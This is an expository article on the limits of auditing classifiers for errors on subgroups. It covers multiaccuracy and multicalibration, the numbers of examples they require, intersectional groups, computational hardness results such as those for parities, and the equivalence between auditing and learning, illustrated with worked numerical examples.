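# Limits of bounded-complexity auditing: which classifier errors an auditor can find

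## What an auditor does and what bounds it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs of faces into "male" or "female", or loan applicants into "will repay" or "will default". Its overall accuracy can be high even when it makes many mistakes on particular kinds of input. Auditing is the search for those kinds of input. In the work discussed here, a second learning algorithm, the auditor, looks for patterns in the classifier's errors by comparing its outputs with correctly labelled examples. The auditor has limited examples and computing time, which limits the kinds of error it can find.

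Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) argue in *Multiaccuracy* that an auditor will miss mistakes that appear "overly-complicated to the bounded auditor" because it lacks either the information or the computation to find them. This claim rests on mathematics. Their experiments on face photographs, census income records and a partly synthetic disease-prediction task also suggested to them that "in many realistic settings" the groups on which a classifier errs are efficiently identifiable, meaning that a feasible algorithm can find them from a feasible number of examples. This second claim generalises from three case studies, so later evidence can strengthen or overturn it.

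### The condition an auditor checks

For an input x, y(x) is the true label (0 or 1) and f(x) is the classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1 that is rounded to give a decision. The difference f(x) − y(x) is called the residual. It is near 0 when the classifier is confident and right, near +1 when the classifier is confident that the label is 1 but the true label is 0, and near −1 in the opposite case.

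The auditor works from an audit set of labelled examples that were not used in training, because a model often fits its training examples much better than new ones. The auditor does not need to look inside the model. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) requires only the model's predictions on held-out data. Audit sets tend to be small. For the income task, Kim and colleagues trained the classifier on 27,145 people and audited it with 3,017.

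A group is any set of inputs that a rule picks out, whether or not it matches a social category. "Women over sixty" is a group, and so is "photographs with a bright background". The test class C is the collection of rules the auditor can try. Each rule c gives every input a number between −1 and 1; the simplest rules give 1 inside a group and 0 outside it. The classifier is multiaccurate if

E[c(x) · (f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α for every c in C,

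where E is the average over the population and α is a small tolerance. In words, no rule in the class lines up with the classifier's errors by more than α. For a rule that marks a group, the left side equals the group's share of the population times the average residual within it. With α = 0.01, a group that makes up 20% of the population can have an average residual of at most 0.05, whereas a group of 2% can have one as high as 0.5. To catch predictions that are too low as well as too high, C must also contain the negative of each rule.

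*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea as accuracy "in expectation". This definition averages the error within each group, so the same tolerance applies to large and small groups. The paper's algorithms assume a minimum group size.

If a classifier wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equal numbers of a group's members, the group's average residual may be zero despite a high error rate. Kim and colleagues therefore ran their auditor on the whole population and then separately on the inputs that the classifier scored above and below one half. Within either part, all the wrong decisions have residuals of the same sign, so their residuals cannot cancel one another.

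### Single attributes and pairs

An example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) shows how much depends on the choice of C. A population has two recorded attributes, race (black or white) and sex (male or female), with a quarter of the people in each combination. A classifier accepts all the black men and white women, and no one else. Its acceptance rates are as follows:

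| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier looks perfectly even when checked by race alone or by sex alone, but it is as uneven as a classifier can be across the four combinations of race and sex.

The example applies to errors as well as acceptance rates if the true labels are coin flips, independent of race and sex. The average residual is then +1/2 among black men and white women and −1/2 among black women and white men. For the rule "is black", the residuals of men and women cancel, so the left side of the multiaccuracy condition is 0. The same holds for "is white", "is male" and "is female". For the rule "is black and male", the left side is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. An auditor whose class contains only single-attribute rules will therefore pass this classifier even at a tolerance α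 of zero, however much data or computing time it has. An auditor that can combine two attributes will fail it at any α below 1/8.

Kearns and colleagues found similar hidden disparities after applying standard learning methods to real datasets. Considering race and sex only separately has also had legal consequences. In 1976 a federal court in Missouri refused to let black women sue General Motors as a combined class when they could not show discrimination against black people generally or women generally.

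Regulations now set some test classes. New York City requires a yearly audit of software that screens job candidates. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says the audit must compare selection or scoring rates across sexes, racial and ethnic categories, and combinations of the two. This minimum class would expose the classifier in the table, but it leaves out age, disability and any pattern in the applications themselves. An auditor may also omit a category with less than 2% of the data. The audits need no true labels because they compare selection rates rather than error rates.

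If an auditor could use every possible rule, only a perfect classifier would pass. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified, if that set can be defined after the fact. The usual remedy is to allow only rules with a short description, such as combinations of up to four attributes or small decision trees. Such a class can still be very large, and its groups may overlap and may have nothing to do with legally protected attributes.

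### Auditing as a learning problem

When the class is small, the auditor can check every rule in it. Cherian and Candès did this for COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Using records on 6,781 people, they checked 58 groups formed from race, gender and age, and flagged those whose false positive rate exceeded the average by more than five percentage points.

For larger classes, auditors turn the search into a prediction problem. The auditor computes the residual, f(x) − y(x), for every example in the audit set and fits a simple model h to predict it from the features of x. The auditor then averages h(x) · (f(x) − y(x)) over fresh examples. If the average is above α, the classifier fails the audit, because the pattern h fitted in the errors also holds on new examples.

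Fresh examples are necessary because an auditor can fit patterns that don't hold on new data. Even if a classifier's errors are random and equally frequent in both directions, a deep enough decision tree can put each misclassified example in its own branch and match the residual almost perfectly on those examples. Kim and colleagues assumed a new sample for every round of auditing in their proofs, and suggested that practitioners with few examples reuse one sample and add noise to limit this overfitting.

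For face images, their auditor was ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and for the income data it was a decision tree at most five levels deep. The choice of learner implicitly sets the test class. For example, a tree of depth five can describe only groups that need at most five conditions. Neither auditor had race or sex among its inputs, so it could find groups defined by them only through correlated features. Developers can also use the fitted model h to diagnose errors, by looking at the inputs to which it gives the most extreme values and asking what they have in common.

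*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that applies this approach to hundreds of models at Meta. Engineers specify features but no groups. The system uses decision trees to find regions where the model's probabilities are off and corrects them, repeating this until the loss on held-out data stops falling. If the first round increases that loss, the system leaves the original model unchanged. In live tests on 27 of the models, it did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24. Platt scaling is a standard correction that uses only the model's score, so this is some evidence that the trees found structure beyond a general tendency to predict too high or too low. But the tests compared the quality of predictions and did not identify the groups behind the gain.

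Tax and colleagues aim for multicalibration, a stricter condition than multiaccuracy. A predictor is multicalibrated if, among the members of each group in C who receive a given predicted value v, the fraction with label 1 is about v. Multiaccuracy requires only that predictions be right on average over each group, so predictions that are too high for some members can offset predictions that are too low for others.

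*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital's risk score. If the score is calibrated over all patients, about 30% of those with a score of 0.3 have the bad outcome. The score can still be systematically too high for older patients and too low for patients at a particular clinic. Multicalibration rules out such errors for every group in the class.

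An equivalent way to look for violations is to try to predict the classifier's mistakes. A probabilistic classifier's output implies an estimate of its expected loss on each input, which is large when the output is near one half and small when it is near 0 or 1. Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, proved that a second model can improve on this estimate if and only if the classifier violates certain forms of multicalibration, so finding these violations and improving on the estimate are equally hard.

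### Too few examples, too much computation

An auditor with a suitable class can still fail for lack of data. The rules of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection contain a worked example with more than 2,500 applicants, in which women's selection rate is 98% of men's. In the breakdown by race and sex, Native American and Alaska Native women have the lowest selection rate, 0.789 times that of white men. But the group has only 17 applicants, of whom the software selected seven. One more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90, so the sample is too small to show whether the disparity is real or due to chance.

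An auditor can have enough data and still lack the computation to check every group, as some arithmetic based on Kearns and colleagues shows. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d groups to protect, but about d/ε² examples are enough to estimate an average for each of them to within ε. If ε = 0.05 and constant factors are ignored, 20 attributes give about a million groups and require 8,000 examples, while 40 attributes give about a trillion groups and require only 16,000.

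An auditor can avoid checking the whole list only if a faster search exists. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a violated group is as hard as a standard learning problem over the same class, which is intractable in the worst case even for simple rules. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends such hardness results to groups on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. But the equivalence also means that any learning method that works on a particular dataset will work as an auditor there.

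When groups are irregular, data limit what an auditor can find. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a random subset of the population, which has no description much shorter than a full list of its members. Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor could not work out from a sample which people outside the sample belong to the subset.

The two resources can also partly replace each other. Okoroafor compared algorithms for building multicalibrated predictors that can examine the whole class with ones that can access it only through an efficient optimisation routine. For rich classes, the efficient algorithms need more examples, by a factor that can approach 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, that is up to ten times as many, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

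A passed audit is therefore relative to the test class, the tolerance and the population from which the audit set was drawn. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) distinguishes the class that an auditor explores from the class over which a guarantee holds, which earlier work often treated as the same. The definitions of Kim and colleagues already allow the two to differ. Multiaccuracy is a condition on every rule in C, whereas an audit tests only the model h that the learning algorithm returned. Unless that algorithm reliably finds a strong rule whenever C contains one, a pass shows only that this search did not find one.

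How tightly the condition limits a group's average residual depends on the tolerance α and the group's share of the population that the auditor samples. At α = 0.01, the condition places no limit on the average residual of a group that makes up 0.5% of that population, because even an average of 1 contributes only 0.005. If the same group makes up a quarter of the population, the limit is 0.04. Kim and colleagues therefore allow for an "aspirational" audit population, which gives historically disadvantaged groups more weight than they have in the world. The same classifier could pass on one population and fail on the other.

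## Errors too irregular for the available data

The inputs that a classifier misclassifies form an error group with an error rate of 100%, so no imperfect classifier can satisfy an auditor who may use every possible rule. Kearns and colleagues describe a complaint on behalf of this group as "overfitting" a fairness constraint. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) similarly notes that people usually require equal rates of false positives and false negatives only across groups with legal or social significance, since some artificial group would always violate the requirement. Auditors who look for unforeseen groups cannot rely on this restriction. The complexity of the groups they can look for depends partly on how many labelled examples they have.

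### The group of all mistakes

Let g(x) be 1 if the classifier's decision on x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Anyone who knows the decision can compute g from the true label by checking whether the two differ, and can recover the true label from g by reversing the decision where g is 1 and keeping it where g is 0. An auditor with an exact description of the errors could therefore correct all of them, so describing them is as hard as describing the true labelling rule with the classifier's help.

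Allowing a small tolerance makes little difference. If the test class C contained every possible rule, it would include the one that gives +1 wherever the classifier's output is too high and −1 wherever it is too low. For this rule, the left side of the multiaccuracy condition is the average absolute residual, so a classifier that met the condition at α = 0.01 would have an average absolute residual of at most 0.01. Every misclassified input has an absolute residual of at least 1/2, so the classifier could misclassify at most 2% of the population. As Kim and colleagues point out, a small sample does not contain enough information to learn the labels this precisely.

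### Random labels, lookup tables and short rules

Some errors have no pattern because the labels are partly random. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts, a year ahead, an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecasts were about as good as year-ahead forecasts could be, yet on A's two dry days the residual is +0.8. An auditor could not have picked out those two days as a group, because nothing known beforehand distinguished them from the other eight.

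When an auditor finds a group of people who did better than a model predicted, the learning algorithm may have overlooked their potential, or they may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this by holding a predictor responsible only for groups that someone could have identified efficiently from the available data.

A classifier can also err on a fixed but scattered set of inputs, like the random subset of the population mentioned earlier or randomly marked entries in a lookup table of every possible input. This error group is real, because the classifier gets the same inputs wrong every time, but it has no short description.

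Suppose a population consists of one million equally likely inputs. The classifier outputs either 0.9 or 0.1, and at each output its decision is right for 90% of inputs, with the mistakes scattered at random. An auditor memorises an audit set of 3,000 examples. Its function h is +1 on each example where the output is too high, −1 where it is too low, and 0 on every other input. The residual f(x) − y(x) is 0.1 in size on correct decisions and 0.9 on mistakes, so the average of h(x) · (f(x) − y(x)) on the audit set is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is nine times a tolerance of 0.02.

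On fresh examples, the memorised entries cover only 0.3% of inputs, so the average falls to 0.003 × 0.18 = 0.00054. To exceed 0.02 on fresh examples, the auditor would have to memorise about 111,000 inputs, or 11% of the population. Memorising would not help with photographs, because exactly the same input almost never comes up twice.

If no input appears twice in the audit set, an auditor cannot tell scattered errors from random labels. To distinguish them, someone would have to collect new labels for the same inputs and see whether the errors recur, which is often impossible. Whether the errors are scattered or the labels are random, the auditor cannot predict from the audit set which new inputs the classifier will get wrong.

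If errors follow a short rule, however, examples in the audit set carry information about inputs outside it. The number of examples the auditor needs depends on how many short rules it has to check.

### How many examples a finite class needs

For one rule c, fixed in advance, each example contributes a value c(x) · (f(x) − y(x)) between −1 and 1. The auditor averages m of these values. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that this average differs from the true population value by more than α:

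P(difference > α) ≤ 2 exp(−mα²/2).

With |C| rules, the chance that at least one average is off by more than α is at most the sum of the individual chances, 2|C| exp(−mα²/2). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (2/α²) ln(2|C|/δ).

With this many examples, all the measured values are within α of the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ. The required number of examples grows only logarithmically with the number of rules, but it quadruples when α is halved.

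For example, the class of rules that fix the values of exactly four out of 40 yes-or-no attributes contains 1,462,240 rules, because there are 91,390 ways to choose the four attributes and 16 ways to set their values. With δ = 0.05 and α = 0.02, the formula gives 5,000 × 17.88, or about 89,000 examples. The table compares this class with others over the same 40 attributes.

| Test class | Number of rules | Examples for α = 0.02 |
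|---|---|---|
| One rule, fixed in advance | 1 | 18,000 |
| Combinations of exactly four attributes | 1.46 million | 89,000 |
| Combinations of any number of attributes | 1.2 × 10^19 | 238,000 |
| Every possible group | 2^(1.1 trillion) | 3.8 × 10^15 |

Allowing combinations of any length multiplies the number of rules by about eight trillion but less than triples the number of examples needed. Allowing every possible group is again equivalent to using a lookup table. There are 1.1 trillion distinct inputs, and under the formula the auditor needs about 3,500 examples per input.

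Kim and colleagues audited one face classifier with 855 images. Their auditor was a linear model, but solving the formula for α with the same number of examples and the four-attribute class gives about 0.20. If the attributes are independent and evenly split, each four-attribute group makes up one-sixteenth of the population. Even if every prediction in such a group were completely wrong, the group would change the test's value by only 0.0625, which is below 0.20, so the audit would not be guaranteed to detect those errors.

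Confirming a suspected pattern takes far less data than ruling out all patterns. Once the auditor has chosen a single function h, it needs only enough fresh examples to test one rule, and 855 would measure h's value to within about 0.09. A small audit set can therefore reveal a large error group even if it is much too small to show that no others exist.

### Infinite classes

Many useful classes contain infinitely many rules. A halfspace, for example, is the group of inputs whose weighted feature sum passes a threshold, and the weights can take any values. For classes of groups, the VC dimension d can replace ln|C|. It is the size of the largest set of inputs from which the class can pick out every possible subset. For halfspaces over 40 numerical features, d is 41. The number of examples grows as (d + ln(1/δ))/α², up to a constant factor. For rules that give graded values, Kim and colleagues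 use metric entropy, the logarithm of the number of rules needed to approximate every rule in the class closely.

The class of all groups has a VC dimension equal to the number of distinct inputs, so if there are infinitely many possible inputs, no finite sample is enough. This is why Kearns and colleagues require a bounded VC dimension. They criticise Zhang and Neill's 2016 auditing method for searching all possible subgroups, which risks overfitting.

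In *Kernel Multiaccuracy* (2025), Long, Alghamdi and colleagues audited a much richer infinite class. They built it from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. The kernel in their experiments equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the inputs move apart. Each rule in the class is a weighted sum of an input's similarities to reference inputs, or a limit of such sums. A cap on each rule's norm limits how large and jagged the rule can be.

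The rule in this class that lines up best with the classifier's errors has an explicit formula:

c*(x) ∝ E[(y(X) − f(X)) · k(x, X)].

To score an input x, the auditor averages the classifier's errors on the audit examples, giving more weight to examples that resemble x. It does not have to search through the rules. The calculation uses the inputs only through their similarities, so the number of examples does not have to grow exponentially with the number of features, as Long and colleagues note.

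On a synthetic dataset, these scores correlated at 0.83 with the errors of a logistic regression classifier. Long and colleagues then used suitably scaled scores to correct several types of classifier on eight datasets drawn from US census records. In most experiments, this brought the remaining error, as measured by their chosen class, below 0.01, with little or no loss in the classifiers' ability to rank cases. They acknowledge that other methods might do better on a measure not built from that class.

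The cap on the norm limits how much data the auditor needs. Without the cap, rules with a suitable kernel can approximate any continuous pattern. But an intricate pattern requires a large norm, and scaling the rule down to meet the cap also reduces its effect on the test. A very narrow kernel does not solve the problem, because a new input then has almost no similarity to any audit example and its score is close to 0, as with the auditor that memorised its examples.

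### Small groups

A group moves the multiaccuracy test only by its share of the population, γ, times its average residual, so auditing small groups takes many examples. A four-attribute group that makes up 1% of the population and has an average residual of 0.2, for instance, moves the test by 0.002. Measuring all 1.46 million rules to within 0.002 takes about 8.9 million examples by the formula above.

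Much of the need for so many examples comes from averaging over the whole population. An auditor that averages only over a group's own members needs about 894 members to measure the group's average residual to within 0.2. A sample of 89,400 contains that many members of a 1% group on average. The number of examples needed then grows as 1/γ instead of 1/γ².

In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) obtained the same dependence for a different condition, that a classifier treat similar groups similarly. Their method learns what counts as similar from experts' judgements of randomly drawn pairs of people. It needs about ln(|C|/δ)/(γτ²) judgements, where τ is the tolerance and γ is the smallest share of the pairs that any comparison in C may cover. They suggest that a regulator could choose the pairs so that the populations it wants to protect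 are well represented, as in an aspirational audit population. However, an auditor looking for unknown groups does not know whom to oversample.

For any fixed sample size, some groups will be too rare to appear in the sample. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, Derhake, Devic and colleagues therefore weight each group's calibration error by the group's size. Without weights, a tiny group could determine the overall result even though no sample of reasonable size would reveal it. They cite earlier experiments in which the group with the worst calibration error was often small.

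### From average residuals to error rates

Kim and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows when multiaccuracy limits the error rate within a group S, even though errors in opposite directions can cancel. The proof uses a rule that gives +1 to members of S with label 0, −1 to members with label 1, and 0 to everyone outside S. Multiplying this rule by the residual never gives a negative number, so nothing cancels, and each misclassified member contributes at least 1/2. If S has share γ and error rate e, the left side of the multiaccuracy condition is therefore at least γe/2. If the rule is in C, that side is at most α, so e ≤ 2α/γ.

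The class need not contain exactly this rule. If it contains one that differs from it by τ on average over the population, the bound becomes

e ≤ 2(α + τ)/γ.

For a group that makes up 20% of the population and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is 10% when τ = 0. If the best rule in C mislabels 5% of the group's members, it differs from the ideal rule by 2 on each of those members, so τ = 2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the bound rises to 30%. If the best rule mislabels a quarter of the members, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

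The proposition therefore gives a useful bound on the error rate for groups that a simple rule in C could have classified well, but not for groups whose labels are random or so irregular that they would have to be listed in a lookup table. Such a group may still have a low error rate, but multiaccuracy does not guarantee it.

### The cost of learning a multicalibrated predictor

Checking a predictor for multicalibration takes only moderately more data than checking it for multiaccuracy. A common measure of multicalibration error takes a group's average residual at each output value, weights it by the share of the population that is in the group and receives that output, and adds up the absolute values. This sum equals the largest result the auditor can get by giving each output value a plus or minus sign. With ten output values, there are 2^10 ways to assign the signs, so the auditor in effect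 checks 1,024 times as many rules. For the four-attribute class with α = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this raises the requirement from about 89,000 examples to about 124,000.

Producing a predictor that meets the condition can take far more examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that about 1/ε³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are necessary and sufficient to guarantee a multicalibration error of at most ε. At ε = 0.01 that is about a million, compared with 10,000 for a predictor calibrated only over the whole population. Ordinary calibration needs fewer because the learner can estimate the overall average and predict it for everyone. The algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues originally proposed needs about 1/ε⁷ examples by the same measure.

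The proof that fewer examples cannot always suffice uses about 1/ε kinds of input. The probability of label 1 rises in steps from one kind to the next, with a hidden shift of about ε up or down at each. The proof adds a small collection of groups that forces any multicalibrated predictor to get these probabilities nearly right. Detecting a shift of size ε for one kind of input takes about 1/ε² examples of it, so covering all the kinds takes about 1/ε³. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, about 1/ε² examples are enough, because the groups divide the population into a fixed number of cells and the learner can predict the average label in each.

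Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, extended the result to predictors that output several linked quantities, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a hospital patient's length of stay. For k ≥ 2 such quantities, the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε^(k+2). Predicting the variance alone can make multicalibration impossible. In their example, one kind of patient always has outcome 1 and another always has outcome 2, in equal numbers. The variance is 0 within each kind but 1/4 over both together, so no set of variance predictions is right for each kind and for the two combined. Predicting the mean as well separates the two kinds and removes the conflict.

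These are worst-case results about learning, and they do not apply to an auditor who only wants to know whether an existing predictor is faulty. Conversely, having enough data to check every predictor in a family does not ensure that any of them is good. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* notes that they may all have large multicalibration errors.

### Distances that no sample can measure

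An auditor might also want to know how much a predictor would have to change to become perfectly multicalibrated. Derhake and colleagues proved in 2026 that in some cases no finite sample is enough to determine this, even with only two groups. Their example has three equally likely inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃. One group contains x₁ and x₂, and the other contains x₂ and x₃. The true probabilities of label 1 are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 + η, where η is zero or a small positive number. The predictor outputs 0.5 for every input.

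If η = 0, the average probability is 0.5 in both groups, so the predictor's distance from multicalibration is 0. If η is positive, the average in the second group is 0.5 + η/2. Predicting that average throughout the second group would conflict with the first group, where the prediction at x₂ must be 0.5. The only multicalibrated predictor is then the one that outputs the true probabilities. Changing to it moves each prediction by at least 0.3, so the distance jumps from 0 to more than 0.3, however small η is. An auditor with a million examples could not distinguish η = 0 from η = 10⁻⁹.

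The ordinary multiaccuracy test does not have this difficulty with the example. The second group changes the test's result by only η/3, so a tiny η produces a violation within any reasonable tolerance. The difficulty comes from measuring the distance to the nearest perfect predictor, because a tiny change in the true probabilities can eliminate that predictor.

Derhake and colleagues considered two alternatives. The first is the largest distance to calibration within any single group, weighted by the group's size. It changes smoothly with the true probabilities, but it can be small even when the predictor is far from any substantially better one. The second adds all intersections of the groups to the class. In the example, this adds the group containing only x₂, where the true probability is 0.2, so the predictor is about 0.3 from multicalibration whether or not η is zero. This distance no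 longer jumps, and a finite sample can estimate it when there are few groups. With many groups, the intersections can divide the population into exponentially many cells, and a sample of realistic size would miss most of them. Derhake and colleagues constructed a case in which no number of examples polynomial in the number of groups is enough to distinguish a distance of 0 from one of 0.5.

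## Error groups that are easy to state and hard to find

An auditor with enough examples can still fail to find an error group that can be described in one sentence. The auditor has to pick the right description out of its whole test class, and for some classes no known method does this in a reasonable time. Parity rules, which depend only on whether a count is odd or even, are a standard example.

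### Ten secret attributes out of a hundred

Suppose a dataset records 100 yes-or-no attributes for each person, and each attribute is present in half the population, independently of the others. The classifier's errors depend on ten attributes, but the auditor does not know which ten. The classifier errs on 30% of people who have an odd number of the ten and on 10% of people who have an even number, so its overall error rate is 20%. The race-and-sex example had the same kind of odd-or-even pattern, called a parity, but with only two attributes.

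A rule that uses fewer than ten attributes leaves out at least one of the secret ones. Whatever the rule requires, half of the people it selects have the omitted attribute, so half have an odd number of secret attributes. The selected group's error rate is therefore 20%, the same as everyone else's. The same is true of a rule that uses 99 attributes if the one it omits is secret.

A decision tree five levels deep, like the one Kim and colleagues used on the income data, would find nothing here. A linear model would also find nothing, because it adds up the effects of single attributes and each of those effects is zero. A tree with ten levels could express the parity, but the usual training methods choose one attribute at a time, and no first choice improves the predictions. The auditor also cannot refine a rough guess, because a set with nine of the secret attributes and one wrong one predicts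 the errors no better than a set with none of them.

The auditor's task would be easy if the classifier erred on exactly the people who have an odd number of ten secret attributes. There are 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten attributes from 100, but each example would rule out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so about 60 examples would leave only the right one. With a few hundred examples, the auditor could find the secret attributes without trying the choices. It could give each attribute an unknown that equals 1 if the attribute is secret and 0 if it is not. Each example then supplies an equation, because the unknowns for the person's attributes add up to an odd number if the classifier erred and to an even number if it did not. A computer can solve these equations in a fraction of a second by elimination, adding them together until each contains a single unknown.

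With error rates of 30% and 10%, only 60% of these equations are correct. Elimination adds equations together, which combines their mistakes. The sum of five is correct 50.016% of the time, barely better than chance, and elimination has to add many more than five. The auditor can instead test every choice against the data. By the formula for finite classes, about 27,000 examples are enough to single out the right choice with 95% confidence. The table shows how long this search takes as both numbers of attributes double, for a computer that tests a million choices per second.

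| | 10 secret attributes of 100 | 20 secret attributes of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible choices | 1.7 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Examples needed | 27,000 | 53,000 |
| Time to test every choice | 200 days | 51 trillion years |

A large company could complete the smaller search by spreading it over many machines, but nobody could complete the larger one. Some methods are faster than testing every choice, but no known method keeps the running time manageable as the number of secret attributes grows.

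### Finding a group means predicting decisions

Kearns and colleagues showed that the difficulty extends beyond parities. Their auditor has the classifier's decision on each person and some of the person's attributes, such as the legally protected ones, but may not have information about the classifier's other inputs. It looks for a group whose acceptance rate differs from the overall rate. They measure a violation by the product αβ, where α is the group's share of the population (not a tolerance, as elsewhere) and β is the difference between the two rates, so a given difference counts for less in a smaller group.

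Suppose the classifier accepts half of all people, and a group's acceptance rate is 1/2 + β. An auditor can use the group to predict the classifier's decisions, by guessing "accepted" for every member and "rejected" for everyone else. The first guess is right for the accepted members, who make up α(1/2 + β) of the population. This is αβ more than half the group. Since the classifier accepts half of all people, its acceptances outside the group must fall short of half by the same αβ. The guess "rejected" is therefore right for (1 − α)/2 + αβ of the population. Together,

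accuracy = α(1/2 + β) + (1 − α)/2 + αβ = 1/2 + 2αβ.

For example, if the classifier accepts 500 of 1,000 people, including 120 of the 200 in the group (60%), then α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. The classifier also accepts 380 of the other 800 people and rejects the remaining 420. The guesses are right for 120 + 420 = 540 people, or 54%, which matches the formula. If the group's acceptance rate is below average, the auditor makes the opposite guesses and does equally well.

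The calculation also works in reverse. A rule that predicts the decisions with an accuracy of 0.54 marks a group with αβ = 0.02, whatever the group's size. Kearns and colleagues' lemma guarantees an accuracy of only 1/2 + αβ, because it uses only the fact that the classifier rejects at least half of the people outside the group. The factor of 2 in the calculation follows from an exact formula in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024).

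That formula also covers classifiers that do not accept exactly half of all people. If a classifier accepts 90%, guessing "accepted" for everyone is right 90% of the time but identifies no group. Hsu and colleagues therefore compare a rule's accuracy with the accuracy it would have if group membership and decisions were unrelated. The difference is 2αβ. Among groups of the same size, the one that best predicts acceptance is the most favoured, and the one that predicts it worst is the most disadvantaged. An auditor looking for halfspaces can therefore search one group size at a time. If it tries sizes from 10% to 90% of the population in 160 equal steps, the largest violation it can find is at most 0.01 below the true maximum.

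Learning theorists call the search for such a predictor weak agnostic learning. If some rule in a class predicts the labels better than chance, the learner must find a rule that also beats chance, though perhaps by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means the learner assumes nothing about how the labels arise. In an audit of acceptance rates, the labels are the classifier's decisions.

Theorem 3.2 of Kearns and colleagues shows that, for classifiers that accept half of all people, an auditing method yields a learning method and vice versa. Suppose an auditor reliably finds a group with a violation of at least γ/2 − ε whenever some group in the class has a violation of γ/2. Then a learner can find a rule with accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ/2 − ε whenever some rule in the class has accuracy of 1/2 + γ. Conversely, suppose a learner reliably finds a rule with accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ − ε whenever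 some rule has accuracy of 1/2 + γ. Then an auditor can find a group with a violation of at least (γ − ε)/2 whenever some group has a violation of γ.

With γ = 0.08 and ε = 0.01, an auditor that finds a violation of 0.03 whenever one of 0.04 exists can be turned into a learner that reaches an accuracy of 0.53 whenever 0.58 is achievable. The exact formula raises the 0.53 to 0.56, so using auditing methods for learning, or learning methods for auditing, loses very little.

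The equivalence holds for error rates as well as acceptance rates. To audit false positive rates, the auditor keeps only the people whose true label is 0 and tries to predict which of them the classifier accepts. If the class consists of parity rules, the auditor must learn a parity from noisy labels.

### Simple classes in the worst case

Because of the equivalence, decades of hardness results about learning also apply to auditing. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find violations among conjunctions or halfspaces on every population. A conjunction is a group that requires several attributes at once, such as "women over sixty who are self-employed". The result also covers groups whose boundaries are curves described by a polynomial of bounded degree. Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2017 that it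 is hard to train a near-optimal linear classifier with equal false positive rates. Kearns and colleagues show that even checking an existing classifier is hard when there are too many groups to list.

Although the theorem shows that some populations are hard for these classes, others can be easy. The 1.2 × 10^19 conjunctions over 40 yes-or-no attributes would take about 385,000 years to check at a million per second. But if the attributes are independent and evenly split, a group defined by six of them covers only 1/64 of the population and cannot have a violation above 0.016. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.02 can therefore ignore all groups defined by more than five attributes. That leaves 22.6 million groups, which take 23 seconds to check at the same rate.

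This shortcut fails when long conjunctions describe large groups. If each of 100 independent attributes is present in 95% of people, any 50 of them define a group containing about 8% of the population, and there are about 10^29 ways to choose the 50. An auditor then needs some other regularity in the data to guide the search.

### Features that follow a bell curve

Hsu and colleagues asked whether auditing becomes easier when the population is as regular as possible. They assumed that a person's d features are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Efficient algorithms exist for learning halfspaces on such data.

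An auditor needs an algorithm whose error rate exceeds the best possible by at most a fixed amount, but some of these algorithms guarantee only an error rate within a constant factor of the best possible. If the best rule predicts the decisions wrongly 46% of the time, a guarantee of at most twice that rate allows 92%, which is useless. Boosting, the usual way to strengthen a weak learner, gives more weight to the examples that the learner got wrong, and the reweighted examples no longer follow a bell curve.

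Such an algorithm exists for homogeneous halfspaces, whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. Under the bell curve, each contains exactly half of the population. Hsu and colleagues used the algorithm to build an approximation scheme. For any tolerance ε, the scheme returns a halfspace whose acceptance rate deviates from the overall rate by an amount within 2ε of the largest deviation in the class. The scheme makes no assumption about the classifier, and they describe it as the first polynomial-time approximation scheme for auditing a nontrivial class of combinatorial subgroups.

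"Polynomial-time" here means polynomial in the number of features, d, when ε is fixed. The scheme needs about d^poly(1/ε) examples, where the exponent is a polynomial in 1/ε. If the exponent were 1/ε, an audit over 100 features with ε = 0.1 would take 100^10, or 10^20, examples. The scheme shows that the task is feasible in theory, but it is impractical. It also covers only groups that make up half of the population, and many error groups are much smaller.

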